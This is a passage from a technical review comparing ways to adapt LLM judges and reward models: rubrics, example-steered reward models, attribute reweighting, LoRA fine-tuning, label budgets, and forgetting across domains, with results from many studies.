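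The Peking University and Tencent team used a related method. Their judge evaluates all the criteria together, while a slowly updated copy is given the same reasoning but only one criterion. Training moves the judge's word-by-word probabilities towards the copy's. For Qwen3-8B, the share of cases in which every verdict matched rose from 22% to 34% on medical conversations and from 22% to 59% on science questions. Qwen3-32B did not improve on medical conversations, but rose from 25% to 42% on science questions.

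Neither method needs human labels, because both use the judge's own verdicts on the separate rules as the target. But if a judge is too strict when it sees one rule at a time, training will make it too strict about the whole set.

Clarifying the rules helped too. In Liao and colleagues' RuleForge system, one model rewrites the rules to make them less ambiguous while another looks for cases the current wording leaves unclear. They ran it ten times and selected the two rule sets with the best training scores. With Gemma as the judge, these rule sets made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations newly consistent, and about 4% newly inconsistent. Both sets added statements about which rules take priority and when exceptions apply.

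This is some evidence for rewriting the rubric, since the judge improved with its weights unchanged. But the improvement was about half as large as the one from training. Gemma was also one of the three judges that became more consistent with OpenAI's ranking of the rules, so similar additions might not help Claude Haiku 5.5 or Muse-Glimmer, which became less consistent.

A simpler protection is to check each criterion in its own call, so that an edit to one cannot affect the verdict on another. With 57 rules this takes 57 calls for every answer, although each check takes much less computation with a probe or a model that generates a single token. The developer still has to decide what happens when two rules conflict. In a blog post about their study, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues suggest that training models on rewards for single rules may itself contribute to inconsistency, though they have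 not tested this.

The results support training a model once to follow any rubric, if the training includes long rubrics. RewardAnything and the NVIDIA model learned from one principle at a time, which gives a model little practice at keeping many rules apart. A scalar model fine-tuned on a domain avoids this problem because it reads no rules, but this also means that nobody can change an individual rule.

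Liao and colleagues did not train a policy with the more consistent judge, so it is unknown how much any of this affects the finished policy.

### Steering by examples instead of rules

In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) built a scalar reward model that takes labelled preference pairs as part of its input and scores a new answer by the standard those pairs demonstrate. A developer can change the standard by changing the pairs, without updating the weights.

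For each answer, the model outputs a utility u, which works like an ordinary reward, and a confidence s. For a pair of answers A and B, these give:

μ = sigmoid(u(A) − u(B))

τ = softplus(s(A)) + softplus(s(B)) + 1, with softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z)

Here μ is the predicted probability that A is better, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and τ is the strength of the evidence. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible values of that probability. The curve has mean μ and narrows as τ grows.

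Training rewards the model for favouring the labelled answer and penalises it for moving away from a flat curve, which represents having no opinion. The penalty has a weight of λ/N, where N is the number of examples in the input and λ is a constant, so the model may become more confident as it sees more examples. Hong and colleagues prove that the best value of μ for a single pair is:

μ* = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

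With λ = 0.1, the limit on the probability is about 0.92 for one example and 0.99 for 16. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has no such limit, so it keeps pushing the probability towards 1.

Hong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on Skywork preference data, with 1 to 16 examples in each input, and tested it with up to 64. Its accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. Without any examples, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 70.2% and a prompted Qwen3-4B judge scored 70.3%. On this benchmark, which has one fixed standard, the examples mostly brought the model level with models that already applied that standard.

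The stronger result comes from reversing the labels. Hong and colleagues gave the model examples in which the more harmful or dishonest answer was labelled as better, and it followed the reversed standard on new pairs up to 89% of the time. Few results in this literature show such a clear reversal. It also shows that the model will reward harmful answers if the examples are labelled that way. Ordinary scalar models given examples in the same way did not benefit from them on RM-Bench.

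The model can also follow a mixed standard. When Hong and colleagues reversed only some of the labels, the share of new pairs on which it followed the reversed standard rose with the share of reversed examples. With 64 examples, the two shares differed by an average of 7.6 percentage points, and the model tracked the mixture more closely than the prompted Qwen3-4B judge did. In a separate comparison with 32 examples, removing the penalty increased the average difference from 10 points to 25.

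Training a model to use examples seems to matter, since adding five labelled comparisons to the prompt made an untrained Qwen3-8B judge less accurate in experiments by Xie and colleagues. But examples lack much of a rubric's appeal, because nobody can read the standard they imply or correct one line of it, and 64 pairs can add tens of thousands of tokens to the input.

Hong and colleagues also used the model as a reward for training a policy on mathematics, with eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as the examples. The policy solved 53.8% of problems in a standard test, compared with 51.4% after training with a Bradley-Terry model and 50.4% with a program that checked the final answers. With λ set to 0.5 instead of 0.1, the policy solved 50.2%, so the advantage depended on λ.

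## How much labelled data does fine-tuning need to beat a rubric?

Fine-tuning requires labelled data, while a developer can write a rubric without any. Existing comparisons don't give a good estimate of how much fine-tuning needs, because they usually gave the trained model far more data than the rubric. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, September 2026) is a fairer test because it compares a rubric, LoRA fine-tuning and a third method, reweighting, on the same four judges and the same 11,765 pairs of answers.

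The pairs come from 17 public datasets, such as votes on chatbot answers, preferences between summaries, and benchmarks where one answer is correct. Standards differ between datasets, so each works like a small domain. Cao and colleagues used three quarters of each dataset for training, which gave them 35,156 training pairs after they removed ties.

### Perceiving attributes and prioritising them

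Reweighting relies on separating how a judge compares two answers on each attribute (perception) from how much each attribute counts towards its overall choice (prioritisation).

In one example, a user asks for the best home workout. Answer A recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer because the right routine depends on the person, while answer B lists exercises. Of 19 judges, 8 preferred A and 11 preferred B. Yet all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found A more insightful. Their disagreement was mostly about which quality mattered more.

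Cao and colleagues had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This excludes two unreliable judges and every comparison where a judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement was 69.5%. Among consistent verdicts, agreement was much lower for factual accuracy (64.2%) than for harmfulness (91.5%).

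When judges agree on the attributes, a developer can adapt the judges to a new standard by changing only the priorities of those attributes, but this cannot fix a judge that gets the facts wrong.

### How reweighting works

Reweighting leaves the judge unchanged and learns how much each attribute should count:

1. The judge compares the two answers on each attribute, once in each order.
2. The program records +1 if A has more of the attribute both times, −1 if B does, and 0 otherwise.
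3. A logistic regression uses the labelled pairs to fit one weight for each attribute.

The prediction is then:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(b + w1 × d1 + … + w87 × d87)

Here d is the recorded comparison, w is the attribute's weight and b is a constant. Suppose A is more specific, B is more concise, they tie on every other attribute, and b is zero. If specificity has a weight of 1.2 and conciseness 0.3, the sum is 0.9 and A has a 71% chance of being preferred. With weights of 0.4 and 1.0, the sum is −0.6 and A's chance falls to 35%. Weights can also be negative, which matters because some sources reward long answers and others penalise them.

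Reweighting learns only 88 numbers for each source, while a LoRA adapter for a large model usually has millions. A label that only identifies the preferred response carries at most one bit of information, so 256 labels provide little information for training the adapter. Cao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on few preference labels is also limited because the labels don't include reasons.

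The method needs fewer labels but more computation. Scoring a pair of answers on 87 attributes, with the answers shown in both orders, takes 174 calls to the judge. Using six attributes reduces this to 12.

### Results for four judges

The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each method chose the labelled answer. "All" means the full training set, which has a median of 2,131 labels per source.

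| Method | Labels per source | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted judge | 0 | 63.79 | 66.74 | 70.79 | 66.91 |
| Reweighting | 32 | 66.02 | 67.21 | 69.96 | 66.67 |
| Reweighting | 256 | 67.78 | 70.80 | 72.46 | 70.16 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 256 | 65.70 | 66.43 | 70.96 | 64.81 |
| Rubric with six criteria | All, to choose the criteria | 66.83 | 68.14 | 73.33 | 68.07 |
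| Reweighting | All | 69.49 | 71.58 | 74.29 | 72.04 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | All | 72.94 | 73.50 | 75.65 | 68.48 |

With 256 labels per source, fine-tuning clearly helped only the smallest judge. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 0.17 points, too little to distinguish from chance, and lowered Llama-4-Scout's by 2.1 points. Reweighting with the same labels beat fine-tuning on all four judges, by 1.5 to 5.4 points.

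With the full training set, fine-tuning overtook reweighting for the three Qwen judges and led by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Cao and colleagues think this may be because fine-tuning can learn trade-offs that vary between questions, while reweighting applies the same weights to every pair in a source.

Llama-4-Scout was the exception. Even when fine-tuned on all the data, it scored 3.6 points lower than with reweighting. The cause is unclear. Fine-tuning may have made the model lose the required output format, which would lower its score because the program counted any verdict it could not read as an error. The learning rate may also have been poor, and LoRA is sensitive to it. Cao and colleagues ran each fine-tuning condition only once, so this could also be one bad run.

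Reweighting's gains varied widely between sources. With the full training set, it raised average accuracy across all 21 judges by 5.5 points, but by only 4.0 points when RM-Bench is excluded. In the RM-Bench pairs that Cao and colleagues used, the better answer was plain and the worse one was elaborately formatted, so learning to prefer plain text was nearly enough to pick the better answer. On JudgeBench, which tests correctness, reweighting lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 88.3% to 79.2%. A judge that can work out the right answer seems to do better by choosing directly than by adding up separate comparisons.

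### Is the rubric comparison fair?

Qwen3.5-27B scored 73.33% with the rubric and 70.96% after fine-tuning on 256 labels, but the rubric was built from much more data. For each judge and source, Cao and colleagues fitted all 87 attribute weights on the full training set, then turned the six attributes with the largest weights into written criteria. They did not test a rubric built from 256 labels, so the result does not show that a rubric beats fine-tuning when labels are scarce.

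When both methods used the full training set, fine-tuning beat the rubric on every judge. Its lead was 6.1 points on Qwen3.5-4B, 5.4 on Qwen3.5-9B, 2.3 on Qwen3.5-27B and 0.4 on Llama-4-Scout. The Llama-4-Scout lead could be due to chance, since an accuracy near 70% on this many pairs has a margin of error of about 0.8 points.

A better rubric might have narrowed the gap, because Cao and colleagues turned the chosen attributes directly into criteria, without the repeated testing and revision that helped in the 70-pair study. Reweighting needed fewer labels, though. With 256 labels per source, it already beat the rubric on every judge except Qwen3.5-27B.

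Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each source, according to an appendix, just as they reweighted separately for each source. A budget of 256 therefore means 256 examples for each model, not one model trained on all 4,352 examples from the 17 sources. This resembles a company adapting a judge to a single department, and it keeps conflicting standards apart. But a model fine-tuned on one source cannot learn anything useful from the other 16, such as the output format or how to spot a factual error. A pooled model might therefore have done better with the same 256 labels per source, although it would have had to satisfy 17 standards at once.

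### Why naming a criterion does not set its weight

The EVALUESTEER results suggested that when criteria conflict and the rubric does not rank them, a judge applies its default weighting. This may be why reweighting beat the rubric by 1.8 to 2.8 points on three judges when both used the same six attributes and the full training set. On Qwen3.5-27B, the two were level.

Cao and colleagues measured the judges' priorities by fitting attribute weights to their verdicts and comparing these with the weights that best predicted the reference labels:

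weight alignment = 100 × (w · w*) / (|w| × |w*|)

Here w is the list of weights inferred from the judge and w* is the target list. The score is 100 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. A related measure, linear explainability, is how often the judge's original attribute comparisons predict its overall verdicts.

| Judge | Alignment, no rubric | Alignment, with rubric | Explainability, no rubric | Explainability, with rubric |
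|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.89 | 54.20 | 77.10 | 74.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.46 | 74.26 | 80.18 | 76.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.21 | 71.53 | 84.58 | 81.99 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 69.89 | 71.87 | 79.38 | 76.17 |

The rubric moved two judges much closer to the target priorities and barely moved Llama-4-Scout. It moved Qwen3.5-4B further from the target, although that judge's accuracy rose by three points. Explainability fell for all four judges, so the rubric did more than change how they combined their original comparisons. It may have changed how they assessed the attributes, but Cao and colleagues did not test this by repeating the attribute comparisons with the rubric in the prompt.

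Judgments can be good despite a low alignment score. Reweighting with six attributes scored only 57 to 60, because it gives the other 81 a weight of zero, but it was more accurate than the rubric on three judges. Attributes such as depth, detail and elaboration overlap, so quite different weights can lead to the same choices. The figures are good evidence that a rubric leaves the weights partly to the judge, but weaker evidence that this reduces accuracy.

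A developer who wants to control the weights can use explicit aggregation, where people choose the weights or learn them from labels, as in reweighting.

### Do other studies agree?

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, found a clear lead for fine-tuning with 500 training labels. They took classification and scoring tasks from published papers and replaced each paper's own model with Jev, a commercial model that answers a question with a probability for every option. They then improved Jev's questions on 13 tasks and compared the results with LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen3.8-27B on the same labels. Their measure was:

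gap closed = (new score − Jev's score with a basic prompt) / (the paper's score − Jev's score with a basic prompt)

| Method | Median gap closed |
|---|---|
| Adjusting Jev's probabilities | 23% |
| Optimised questions for Jev | 72% |
| Fine-tuning a smaller text classifier | 59% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen3.8-27B | 97% |

LoRA scored 3.7 points higher than the optimised questions on average. It was significantly ahead on six tasks and behind on none.

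The optimised questions are close to a rubric combined with reweighting. A language model examines the errors and proposes new questions over four rounds, and a logistic regression learns how to turn Jev's answers into a label. GEPA, a standard prompt optimiser, scores each question by whether the model's own answer is right. In its ordinary form, it closed 35% to 40% of the gap on eight of the tasks, compared with 72% for the new method. Šuppa and Kopčan think the most important difference is that the new method fits the regression before scoring a question.

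Labels also reveal conventions that the written definitions omit. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups, while Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts rather than the annotators' 150. Adding sentences that stated such conventions to the basic questions raised scores by 2.5 points. The full optimised questions raised them by 14.4 points, so most of that gain came from something other than stating the conventions.

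The text and fine-tuning results come from different models, but this probably does not explain LoRA's lead. When Qwen3.8-27B answered the questions written for Jev, it closed only 65% of the gap from its own starting score. The comparison also favours the text method, because Šuppa and Kopčan developed their question search on eight of the tasks, including the test data, and tuned LoRA only lightly.

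The disagreement with *JudgeProfile* is smaller than it looks, because the optimised questions and LoRA both used 876 to 1,500 labels, including validation data. That is several times the 256 labels at which fine-tuning failed. The type of label probably matters too, since a model needs more examples to learn a standard from noisy labels. Classification tasks have definitions that annotators try to apply consistently, while people voting on chatbot answers often disagree. Even after reweighting on thousands of such votes, the best of the 21 judges matched only about 67% of new ones.

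With fewer labels, the evidence favours methods that fit few parameters. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) improved frozen judges by using a few human labels to fit a small statistical model to their outputs. In preliminary tests, *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) found that adjusting a judge's outputs was competitive when labels were few, while methods that used learned representations gained more from extra labels.

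How much a few labels help also depends on the data. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained probes on 50 frozen judges. The probes raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 75.8% on the hard part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better, but only from 51.6% to 54.0% on JudgeBench. Across eight benchmarks, the gains were largest where answer length alone predicted the label well. Length does not explain all of the LLMBar gain, since some of it remained after controls for length and other surface features. But the pattern fits reweighting's large gain on RM-Bench, and it means that the number of labels needed on one dataset may not apply to another.

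### Do written criteria catch up with enough data?

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a preference written criteria can capture when labels are plentiful. Its 42 tasks include predicting which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers voted for, and many of the tasks have tens or hundreds of thousands of examples.

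Spangher and colleagues used four methods to discover criteria from the labelled texts, had language models or programs score each text on those criteria, and trained a model to combine the scores. They compared this model with a LoRA-trained Llama-3.1-8B that could also read the text, and the Llama model performed better in every field. They estimate that criteria capture at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in a group that includes creative writing and peer review.

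The gap persisted after Spangher and colleagues adjusted for the estimated value of criteria they had missed. They made this estimate using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen animals from how often they catch the same ones again. If new rounds of discovery keep producing criteria that earlier rounds had already found, few useful ones are likely to remain.

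This supports the argument that experts' labels can contain something they cannot write down, though Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have shown that unspoken knowledge explains the gap. Their texts are also mostly finished human work rather than pairs of AI answers, so the percentages may not apply to reward models.

### Where fine-tuning takes the lead

*JudgeProfile* has no fine-tuning results between 256 labels and the full training set, so the crossover has to be estimated. If every doubling of the labels in that range adds the same number of points, fine-tuning would draw level at roughly these counts:

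| Judge | Labels per source to match the rubric | Labels per source to match reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 360 | 570 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 430 | 1,100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 750 | 780 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1,700 | More than the full set |

The rubric column compares fine-tuning on the given number of labels with a rubric whose criteria came from the full set of labels. A rubric learned from fewer labels would probably be weaker, so fine-tuning might need fewer labels to overtake it. Fine-tuning could need more labels to overtake a carefully revised rubric.

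Below about 100 labels, a rubric is the safest choice. None of these studies compared a rubric with fine-tuning of the same judge at that size, so this rests on the 70-pair rubric and on RewardHarness, which used 100 examples. Reweighting is risky with so few labels, because using 32 per source slightly lowered accuracy for two of the four judges. Between about 128 and 500 labels, reweighting is the best-supported method for preference pairs.

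Between 500 and 2,000 labels, it is uncertain whether fine-tuning or a rubric does better. Šuppa and Kopčan found LoRA fine-tuning ahead near the bottom of this range on classification tasks. For preference pairs, estimates of the point where fine-tuning overtakes a rubric mostly fall between 400 and 1,100. Above 2,000 labels, fine-tuning is more likely to do better, although it can still lose to reweighting, as it did with Llama-4-Scout.

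These boundaries could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because they come from four judges with one fine-tuning run per condition. They also apply to each domain separately, so a company with ten domains might need 10,000 labels, 1,000 for each. At the rates Skywork paid, that is affordable for many ordinary domains, but if a cardiologist needs ten minutes per label, 1,000 labels would take about 167 hours.

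## Does fine-tuning on a new domain damage the old ones?

A company with labels for ten domains could fine-tune ten separate adapters or train one reward model on each domain in turn. One model is simpler to run, but every round of training changes weights that the earlier domains depend on. The resulting loss of accuracy on those domains can be negligible, or so large that the model ranks most of their preference pairs incorrectly.

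### How training on one domain changes another

Each training step moves the weights a small distance against the gradient of the new domain's loss. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The same step changes the old domain's loss by about:

change in old loss ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

Here η is the step size, g_old and g_new are the gradients of the two losses, and the dot denotes their inner product, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The inner product is positive when the gradients point in similar directions, and the step then lowers both losses. If they point in opposing directions, it is negative and the old domain's loss rises.

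For example, a scalar reward model might have only two weights, one for accuracy and one for length, both equal to 1. The better medical answer is more accurate and longer, while the better customer-service answer is also more accurate but shorter.

| | Medical pair | Customer-service pair |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the better answer (accuracy, length) | (1, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Lead in total score | 2 | −1 |
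| Loss | 0.127 | 1.313 |
| Gradient | (−0.12, −0.12) | (−0.73, 1.46) |

The inner product of the gradients is about −0.09. One step on the customer-service pair with η = 0.1 lowers that pair's loss by 0.25 and raises the medical pair's loss by 0.009. The model still ranks the medical pair correctly, so its accuracy hasn't changed yet.

Further steps keep lowering the weight on length, which reaches zero by the time the model gives the right customer-service answer a probability of 82%. The model can then no longer rank two medical answers that are equally accurate but differ in length.

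The formula applies to a single small step. If the model has just finished training on the old domain, g_old is close to zero and the first steps do little harm. The damage then grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move, and it grows fastest when they move in the directions that most affect performance on the old domain.

### Judges that became classifiers

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four early judges that other groups had fine-tuned from open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Each did well on the kind of test it was trained for and much worse on others.

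Prometheus, a fine-tuned judge, was trained to score single answers. On its own test, its scores correlated at 0.86 with the reference scores. When researchers asked it to compare two answers from another judge's test, it matched only 24.6% of the labels. This rose to 54.2% when they had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores. Much of the problem was therefore the unfamiliar format.

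New instructions also had little effect on the judges. Two of them kept to their trained format and gave no explanation when asked to explain before choosing. Auto-J, another of the four, was no better at detecting factual errors or toxic messages when its prompt named the quality to check. On a safety test, however, naming safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it had not lost all ability to use a criterion.

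Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned the judges into task-specific classifiers. As evidence, they trained one version of the same backbone model to write out verdicts and another as a plain classifier, and the two scored 82.4% and 82.2% on one of the tests. But they compared the judges with GPT-4, not with the same models before fine-tuning. The judges may never have had some of the abilities they lack, so the study is stronger evidence that their abilities are narrow than that fine-tuning removed any.

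### A general reward model after one new domain

In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) took measurements before and after fine-tuning. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions from the Alpaca dataset in four roles: a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk-show host and a poet. Alpaca's original answers served as a fifth, "normal" domain. In each domain, the answer written for that domain counted as the better one.

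The researchers first trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, as a general reward model on Anthropic's comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then fine-tuned five copies of it, each on one domain. The general model had not been trained on WebGPT or GPT-4-LLM, two other general preference datasets.

| Fine-tuned on | Helpful | Harmless | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
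| Nothing further | 73.00 | 72.53 | 64.02 | 90.81 | – |
| Academia | 70.71 | 73.53 | 64.02 | 87.82 | 80.94 |
| Business | 70.28 | 73.40 | 60.98 | 86.78 | 78.16 |
| Entertainment | 71.73 | 70.80 | 55.34 | 77.77 | 88.29 |
| Literature and art | 72.66 | 72.79 | 62.35 | 89.11 | 84.87 |
| "Normal" | 68.24 | 73.27 | 39.02 | 33.05 | 92.10 |

The model's accuracy losses were modest on the preferences it had trained on. Helpfulness accuracy fell by 0.3 to 4.8 points, and harmlessness accuracy rose in four of the five cases. The losses were larger on the two datasets it had never trained on, where its earlier accuracy came from generalising.

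The 33% accuracy in the "normal" result is well below chance, so the model had learned to prefer the answers it used to reject. A likely reason is that an older GPT-3 model wrote the Alpaca answers, while GPT-4-LLM uses quality scores from GPT-4, which may favour the style of newer models. If so, the two standards and their gradients would have conflicted directly.

Broader training beforehand gave some protection. When Cheng and colleagues included WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM in the general training, accuracy on GPT-4-LLM fell by less than 0.4 points after fine-tuning on any of the four role-based domains. But fine-tuning on the "normal" domain still reduced GPT-4-LLM accuracy from 96.84% to 78.50%. The broader training also slightly lowered average accuracy on the four role-based domains themselves, from 83.07% to 82.16%.

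Cheng and colleagues also recommend training the reward model to imitate the preferred answers while it learns to rank them. Their final scores offer little support for this. At the imitation weight they recommend, accuracy on helpfulness after business training was 70.28%, the same as without imitation. A weight ten times larger raised helpfulness accuracy to 71.85% but lowered business accuracy from 78.16% to 72.75%.

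Each copy had only one round of domain training, so the study does not show whether losses build up over a third or fourth domain.

### Updating a judge for newer answers

A developer may need to retrain a judge even if the domain stays the same, because the models it scores keep changing. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on pairs of answers to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. Some pairs came from older, weaker models and others from newer, stronger ones. A judge got credit only if it chose the correct answer both when that answer was shown first and when it was shown second.

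Judges trained on older answers were less accurate on newer ones. Singh and colleagues take this as a failure to generalise, but the untrained judges also did worse on the newer answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, so those answers were probably harder to judge. Training on newer answers instead of older ones raised accuracy on the newer ones, which is better evidence that judges go out of date. The gain was only 0.3 to 2.0 points with supervised fine-tuning, but 4.3 to 7.0 points with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of good and bad outputs, here written judgments.

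Singh and colleagues then used DPO to further train the older-answer DPO judges on newer answers. A setting called β controls how strongly DPO holds the model to its starting version. The table shows accuracy on questions the judges had not seen in training.

| Training | Mistral-24B, older answers | Mistral-24B, newer answers | Ministral-8B, older answers | Ministral-8B, newer answers | Llama-3.1-8B, older answers | Llama-3.1-8B, newer answers |
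|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older answers only | 68.56 | 65.36 | 56.41 | 54.86 | 39.41 | 33.94 |
| Older, then newer, β = 1.0 | 66.83 | 66.08 | 55.28 | 54.84 | 40.07 | 37.22 |
| Older, then newer, β = 0.1 | 64.45 | 62.37 | 54.67 | 53.13 | 40.09 | 38.41 |
| Newer answers only | 66.30 | 69.73 | 57.15 | 59.15 | 39.61 | 40.91 |

With β = 1.0, which kept the judges closer to their starting models, the two Mistral judges lost 1.7 and 1.1 points on older answers after the extra training, while the Llama judge improved slightly. With the lower β, Mistral-24B lost 4.1 points on older answers and also got worse at newer ones. The higher β helped both Mistral judges but limited how much the Llama judge learned from the newer answers.

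Singh and colleagues conclude that continual training adapts a judge in a more balanced way than training on only one kind of answer. But their results suggest that starting again from the original model works better. Judges trained only on newer answers scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher on those answers than the best continually trained version, and on older answers they scored either higher or at most about half a point lower. The comparison is somewhat unfair to continual training, which had one pass through the newer data instead of three.

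A developer who tested only on questions from the training set would have missed the forgetting and concluded that the judge had improved. After the extra training with β = 1.0, Mistral-24B's accuracy fell on unseen questions but rose from 76.57% to 78.22% on training-set questions paired with new answers from older models. The second round of training had reused those questions.

### Reward models on unfamiliar datasets

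Two helpfulness datasets can favour different answers. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained scalar reward models with LoRA on one dataset and tested them on others in the same group.

Llama-3.1-8B trained on the original labels of HelpSteer3 ranked 60.98% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs correctly, compared with 72.64% for the same base model trained on Anthropic's own pairs. Across all combinations, the average gap between training on another dataset and training on the target dataset was 5.22 points. In some cases, training on the other dataset gave better results. A model trained on RAIL, a dataset about responsible AI, scored 96.48% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 89.28%.

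This measures transfer to datasets the model has never trained on, rather than forgetting in the strict sense. But Le and colleagues also tested a remedy, Anchor, that may apply to forgetting. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and penalises the reward model when its internal states move away from the copy's. In these tests, a smaller model supplied the training labels.

For the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring raised accuracy from 54.42% to 61.15% on Anthropic's pairs and from 75.74% to 77.60% on HelpSteer3 itself. It added 14% to the training time in a representative run. Simpler restrictions, such as stopping early or using a smaller adapter, helped less. But for a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring lowered accuracy on Anthropic's pairs from 59.39% to 56.82%.

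Le and colleagues tried three penalties for drifting from a frozen copy of a general language model. The weakest worked best, because stronger ones kept the model from learning the new preferences. To protect an old domain, a developer would presumably penalise drift from the reward model that had already learned it, but this study did not test that.

### Indirect evidence from policies

Studies of forgetting in policies are only indirect evidence about reward models, though they matter more for judges, which also generate text.

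Several of these studies use KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p × log(p / q)

If a judge gave the correct verdict a probability of 0.9 before fine-tuning and 0.8 afterwards, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037 with natural logarithms.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with many settings, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at the same accuracy on the new task.

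Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task. The divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small experiment on images of digits. In the image experiment, the size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used.

The image experiment also tested whether reinforcement learning itself was responsible for the reduced forgetting. The model had to say whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different sets of labels were correct. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the starting model's own probabilities, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The choice of labels seems to matter more than the training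 algorithm.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They attribute this to on-policy data, meaning answers the model generates itself during training. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the current model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, but generating answers only once, before training, was not enough.

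This advice does not apply to a scalar reward model, which generates no answers. It could apply to a judge that writes its reasoning. It also fits the RewardAnything ablation in which supervised training left the judge worse than its backbone, although the missing reasoning may explain that result.

Reinforcement learning can still cause a lot of forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy because they covered only a narrow range of tasks or used old datasets that the models might have seen before. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, on five recent tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts.

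| Training method | Average just after learning each task | Average after all five tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.14 |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
| CPO, Luo and colleagues' method | 69.73 | 67.32 | 2.41 |

The results here contradict the idea that reinforcement learning causes hardly any forgetting, although it still caused less than supervised fine-tuning. The KL penalty reduced the drop by 4.4 points on this model, but Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit across the three model sizes they tested.

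They argue that the usual penalty measures the wrong thing because it compares the models on prompts from the new task, while forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on old tasks. This conflicts with *RL's Razor* less than it first appears to. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence on the new task predicts which of many training runs will forget most, but this does not mean that limiting the divergence protects any particular old task. A reward model's developer can often avoid the question by keeping some old preference pairs and testing on them directly.

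### What restoring the old version guarantees

Putting back an old rubric restores the old judge exactly, provided that the weights, the rest of the prompt and the sampling settings are the same. A judge that samples its verdicts will still vary from run to run. With a commercial model, the provider may update the weights, so the old rubric may not bring back the old judge.

A separately stored LoRA adapter also preserves the original model, because detaching it leaves the original weights unchanged. If the adapter has been merged into the weights, reloading the original weights is safer than subtracting the adapter, because rounding can leave small differences. If a developer merges a medical adapter and then trains a customer-service adapter on top, removing the customer-service adapter restores the medical model, not the original.

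A LoRA adapter does not protect performance on old domains while it is attached. Le and colleagues used LoRA for all their models, and those models still did poorly on some unfamiliar datasets. Training one adapter on ten domains in turn can make it worse at the earlier ones, just as it can when training any other weights.

Forgetting is therefore an argument only against fine-tuning that repeatedly trains weights shared across domains. A company that trains ten adapters from the same frozen model can add an eleventh without changing the scores from the first ten. The same is true of ten separate, fully fine-tuned copies.

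### Replay and KL penalties

A developer who needs a single set of weights can reduce forgetting, but the usual methods do not guarantee that the old judgments will survive. The simplest is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. If a fraction ρ of the examples are old, the change in the old loss becomes:

change in old loss ≈ −η × [(1 − ρ)(g_old · g_new) + ρ|g_old|²]

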